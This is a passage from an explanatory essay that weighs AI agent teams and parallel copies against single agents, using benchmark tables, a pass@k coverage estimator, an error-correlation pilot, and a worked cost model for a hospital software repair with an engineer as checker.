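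The copies should be compared with the best single worker available, not an average one. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) shows how much this matters. The company had two models build fifty web applications, each working both alone and as a lead agent with up to five helpers at a time. It also varied the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons. The score is the share of an application's tests that passed, and the table gives the mean cost and median time per application.

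| Model and effort | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 minutes | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 minutes |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 minutes | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 minutes | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 minutes | 93.2%, $122, 174 minutes |

In the first row, using a team raised the score by 7.3 points, the only gain that chance can't easily explain. A single Sol agent at maximum effort scored four points higher than that team, but cost $1.75 more and took 26 minutes longer. One Opus agent at medium effort did at least as well as any arrangement of Sol agents and cost less than half as much as the best Sol team, so a firm that compared Sol only with more copies of Sol would have missed the cheapest way to get a good result.

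Vals AI ran each arrangement once, so it may have missed some real gains. For Opus at maximum effort, the effect of using a team could plausibly be anything from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

A single agent should also get the same total budget as the team, or gains from extra computing will look like gains from teamwork. Tao Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, gave single agents and six kinds of team the same tools and rules on ten sets of problems, all using GPT-4.1. At most one kind of team beat the single agent on average, and its lead was small enough to be due to chance. The others were 2.6 to 11.3 points behind and cost more for the accuracy they achieved.

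Comparing teams with single agents at equal cost may be fairer than comparing them at equal token counts, because tokens differ in price. Most of the extra cost of Vals AI's teams came from helpers repeatedly reading text the system had already stored, which is billed at a large discount. With Opus at maximum effort, the helpers read a median of 224 million of these discounted tokens per application, compared with 55 million for an agent working alone.

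If one agent can't use a large budget in a single attempt, it can make several separate attempts and let the checker choose among them. *s³* (2026), which trained teams of agents to communicate, explains why this is a hard baseline for a team to beat. If any agent could find the answer alone, separate attempts also improve as their number grows. A team that communicates can still do better by not searching the same place twice, or by following up each other's discoveries. If each agent holds a different part of the information, no number of separate attempts can replace communication.

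The hospital should test increasing numbers of copies, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16, and run each size several times. Otherwise it may miss the size at which results start to get worse. Trammell suggests a similar experiment to find the ceiling on parallel research. Larger and larger groups of agents would work for a fixed time on one problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and then repeat the work with better coordination tools.

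Each step also gives an estimate of λ. If one agent takes 20 hours and 16 agents take four, λ is log 5 / log 16, or 0.58. The hospital should use elapsed time for this calculation. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares elapsed time with the total time agents spend running models and tools, which shows how much of the work overlapped. But this comparison can overstate the speedup when agents do unnecessary work. If four agents work side by side for an hour each, the total is four times the elapsed time, but if one agent could have done the job in two hours, the team was only twice as fast.

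Finally, the hospital should report coverage separately from the delivered result, which is the number of faults it would have repaired after choosing one answer for each. If a flawed checker leaves the delivered result far below coverage, a better checker will help more than extra copies.

### Estimating coverage and shared errors from a pilot

Measuring coverage at N = 50 doesn't require running fifty copies again and again. The hospital can make n attempts at a fault, with n larger than N, and count the successes, c. The best estimate of the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

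1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N),

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts out of n. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI popularised this estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021).

Suppose 4 of 200 attempts succeed. Choosing fifty of the 200 at random misses all four successes with probability

(150 × 149 × 148 × 147) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 0.313,

so the estimate for N = 50 is about 69%. It would be simpler to take the success rate of 2% and calculate 1 − 0.98^50, but that gives 64%. This simpler method gives too low a figure on average, because underestimating the success rate lowers the result by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The formula with combinations is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the pilot its average would equal the true coverage.

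The estimate can still be far off in a single pilot. With 4 successes in 200 attempts, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 0.55% to 5%, which would put the true coverage at N = 50 between 24% and 92%. The hospital should therefore calculate the estimate for each of its forty faults and average the results. It also can't use the formula for more attempts than it made, so it can't estimate coverage at N = 1,000 from a pilot of 200 attempts.

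A smaller pilot can estimate how correlated the copies' errors are. Suppose the hospital runs the agent five times on each of the forty faults, which costs $200 at $1 per run. The agent repairs eight faults every time, eight more in two runs out of five, and the other 24 never. The average success rate, p̄, is 28%.

The next step is to work out how often two attempts at the same fault both succeed. For a fault with c successes in n attempts, this share is c(c − 1)/(n(n − 1)), which is 1 for the eight easy faults, 0.1 for the next eight and 0 for the rest. The average, s, is 0.22. If errors were independent, it would be about 0.28², or 0.08. The error correlation is approximately

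ρ = (s − p̄²) / (p̄(1 − p̄)) = (0.22 − 0.078) / 0.202 = 0.70.

However many copies voted, their votes would then carry about as much information as those of 1.4 independent copies. The hospital would learn from a $200 pilot that a vote among 1,000 copies is a waste of money. Coverage in the same pilot is 40%, well above the 28% for one attempt, so a good checker would be worth having.

Bertalanič and Fortuna draw similar practical conclusions from tests with small models. When a single copy was usually right, three to five copies, each revising its own answers, helped as much as a larger team would. On harder problems, adding copies was useful up to about ten. Debate used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective copy as self-revision.

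### The cost of one repair

We can use the example of the hospital's lost appointments to calculate costs in dollars. The success rates below are illustrative, but the token prices are real. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in September 2026. Storing input for later use cost 25% extra, and reading stored input cost 90% less.

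Suppose in an hour-long attempt, a copy reads and stores 60,000 tokens of code and test results ($0.30), writes 15,000 tokens ($0.30) and re-reads a million stored tokens ($0.40). The attempt costs $1. As before, the engineer costs $1,000 for an eight-hour day and repairs the fault 90% of the time, while each copy has a 2% chance of proposing a correct repair. Installing a wrong repair does $2,000 of harm, because the hospital loses more appointments before anyone notices.

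If the copies work alone, 150 of them attempt the repair and another ten write tests, for $160 in total. If every correct repair passes those tests but a fifth of the wrong ones do too, only 9% of the repairs that pass are correct, and 20 attempts would have done nearly as well as 150.

When acting as checker, the engineer first spends three hours writing a test that makes the software lose an appointment on demand. Every correct repair passes the test, as do 1% of the wrong ones. The engineer then reads the repairs that pass, at ten minutes each, and installs the first that looks right. Suppose the engineer accepts every correct repair and a fifth of the wrong ones they read. If they accept none, they do the whole job themselves.

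| | Engineer alone | Copies alone | Copies with the engineer as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's time for testing, reading or repairing | $1,000 | $0 | $402 |
| Copies | $0 | $160 | $150 |
| Engineer takes over after a failure | $0 | $0 | $36 |
| Average harm from wrong repairs | $200 | $1,815 | $179 |
| Total | $1,200 | $1,975 | $767 |
| Chance of a correct repair | 90% | 9% | 91% |
| Time | 8 hours | About 2 hours | About 4.5 hours |

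When the engineer checks the copies' repairs, the copies match the engineer's reliability in about half the time, and the total cost falls by about a third. The engineer reads only one or two repairs on average and spends almost all the remaining time writing the test. This is cheaper than using the engineer alone as long as the test takes less than about six and a half hours to write. If the same test also works for the next fault, that repair costs about $390.

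But the test and the engineer's reading have to catch different mistakes. If the engineer has misunderstood the fault, the test may pass the same wrong repairs that look right to the engineer. Reading also can't replace the test. Without the test, 98% of the repairs the engineer reads would be wrong. The engineer would accept about one in five of the wrong ones, so only 9% of the accepted repairs would be correct, no better than when the copies work alone.

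The result depends most on whether each copy has any chance of repairing this fault. If none does, the hospital pays for the test and the copies, has a 26% chance of installing a wrong repair, and otherwise needs the engineer anyway, for an average total of about $1,960. The hospital should therefore try the copies first only if it thinks the chance that they can repair the fault is at least 64%. The pilot on past faults can help the hospital estimate that chance if the pilot includes faults of the same kind.

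A better model may also be worth its price. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra used the same number of tokens per attempt and succeeded 5% of the time, sixty attempts would cost the same $150 and the total would fall to about $667. Most of the saving would come from fewer wrong repairs passing the test. The hospital would first have to measure the test's error rate on Astra's repairs.
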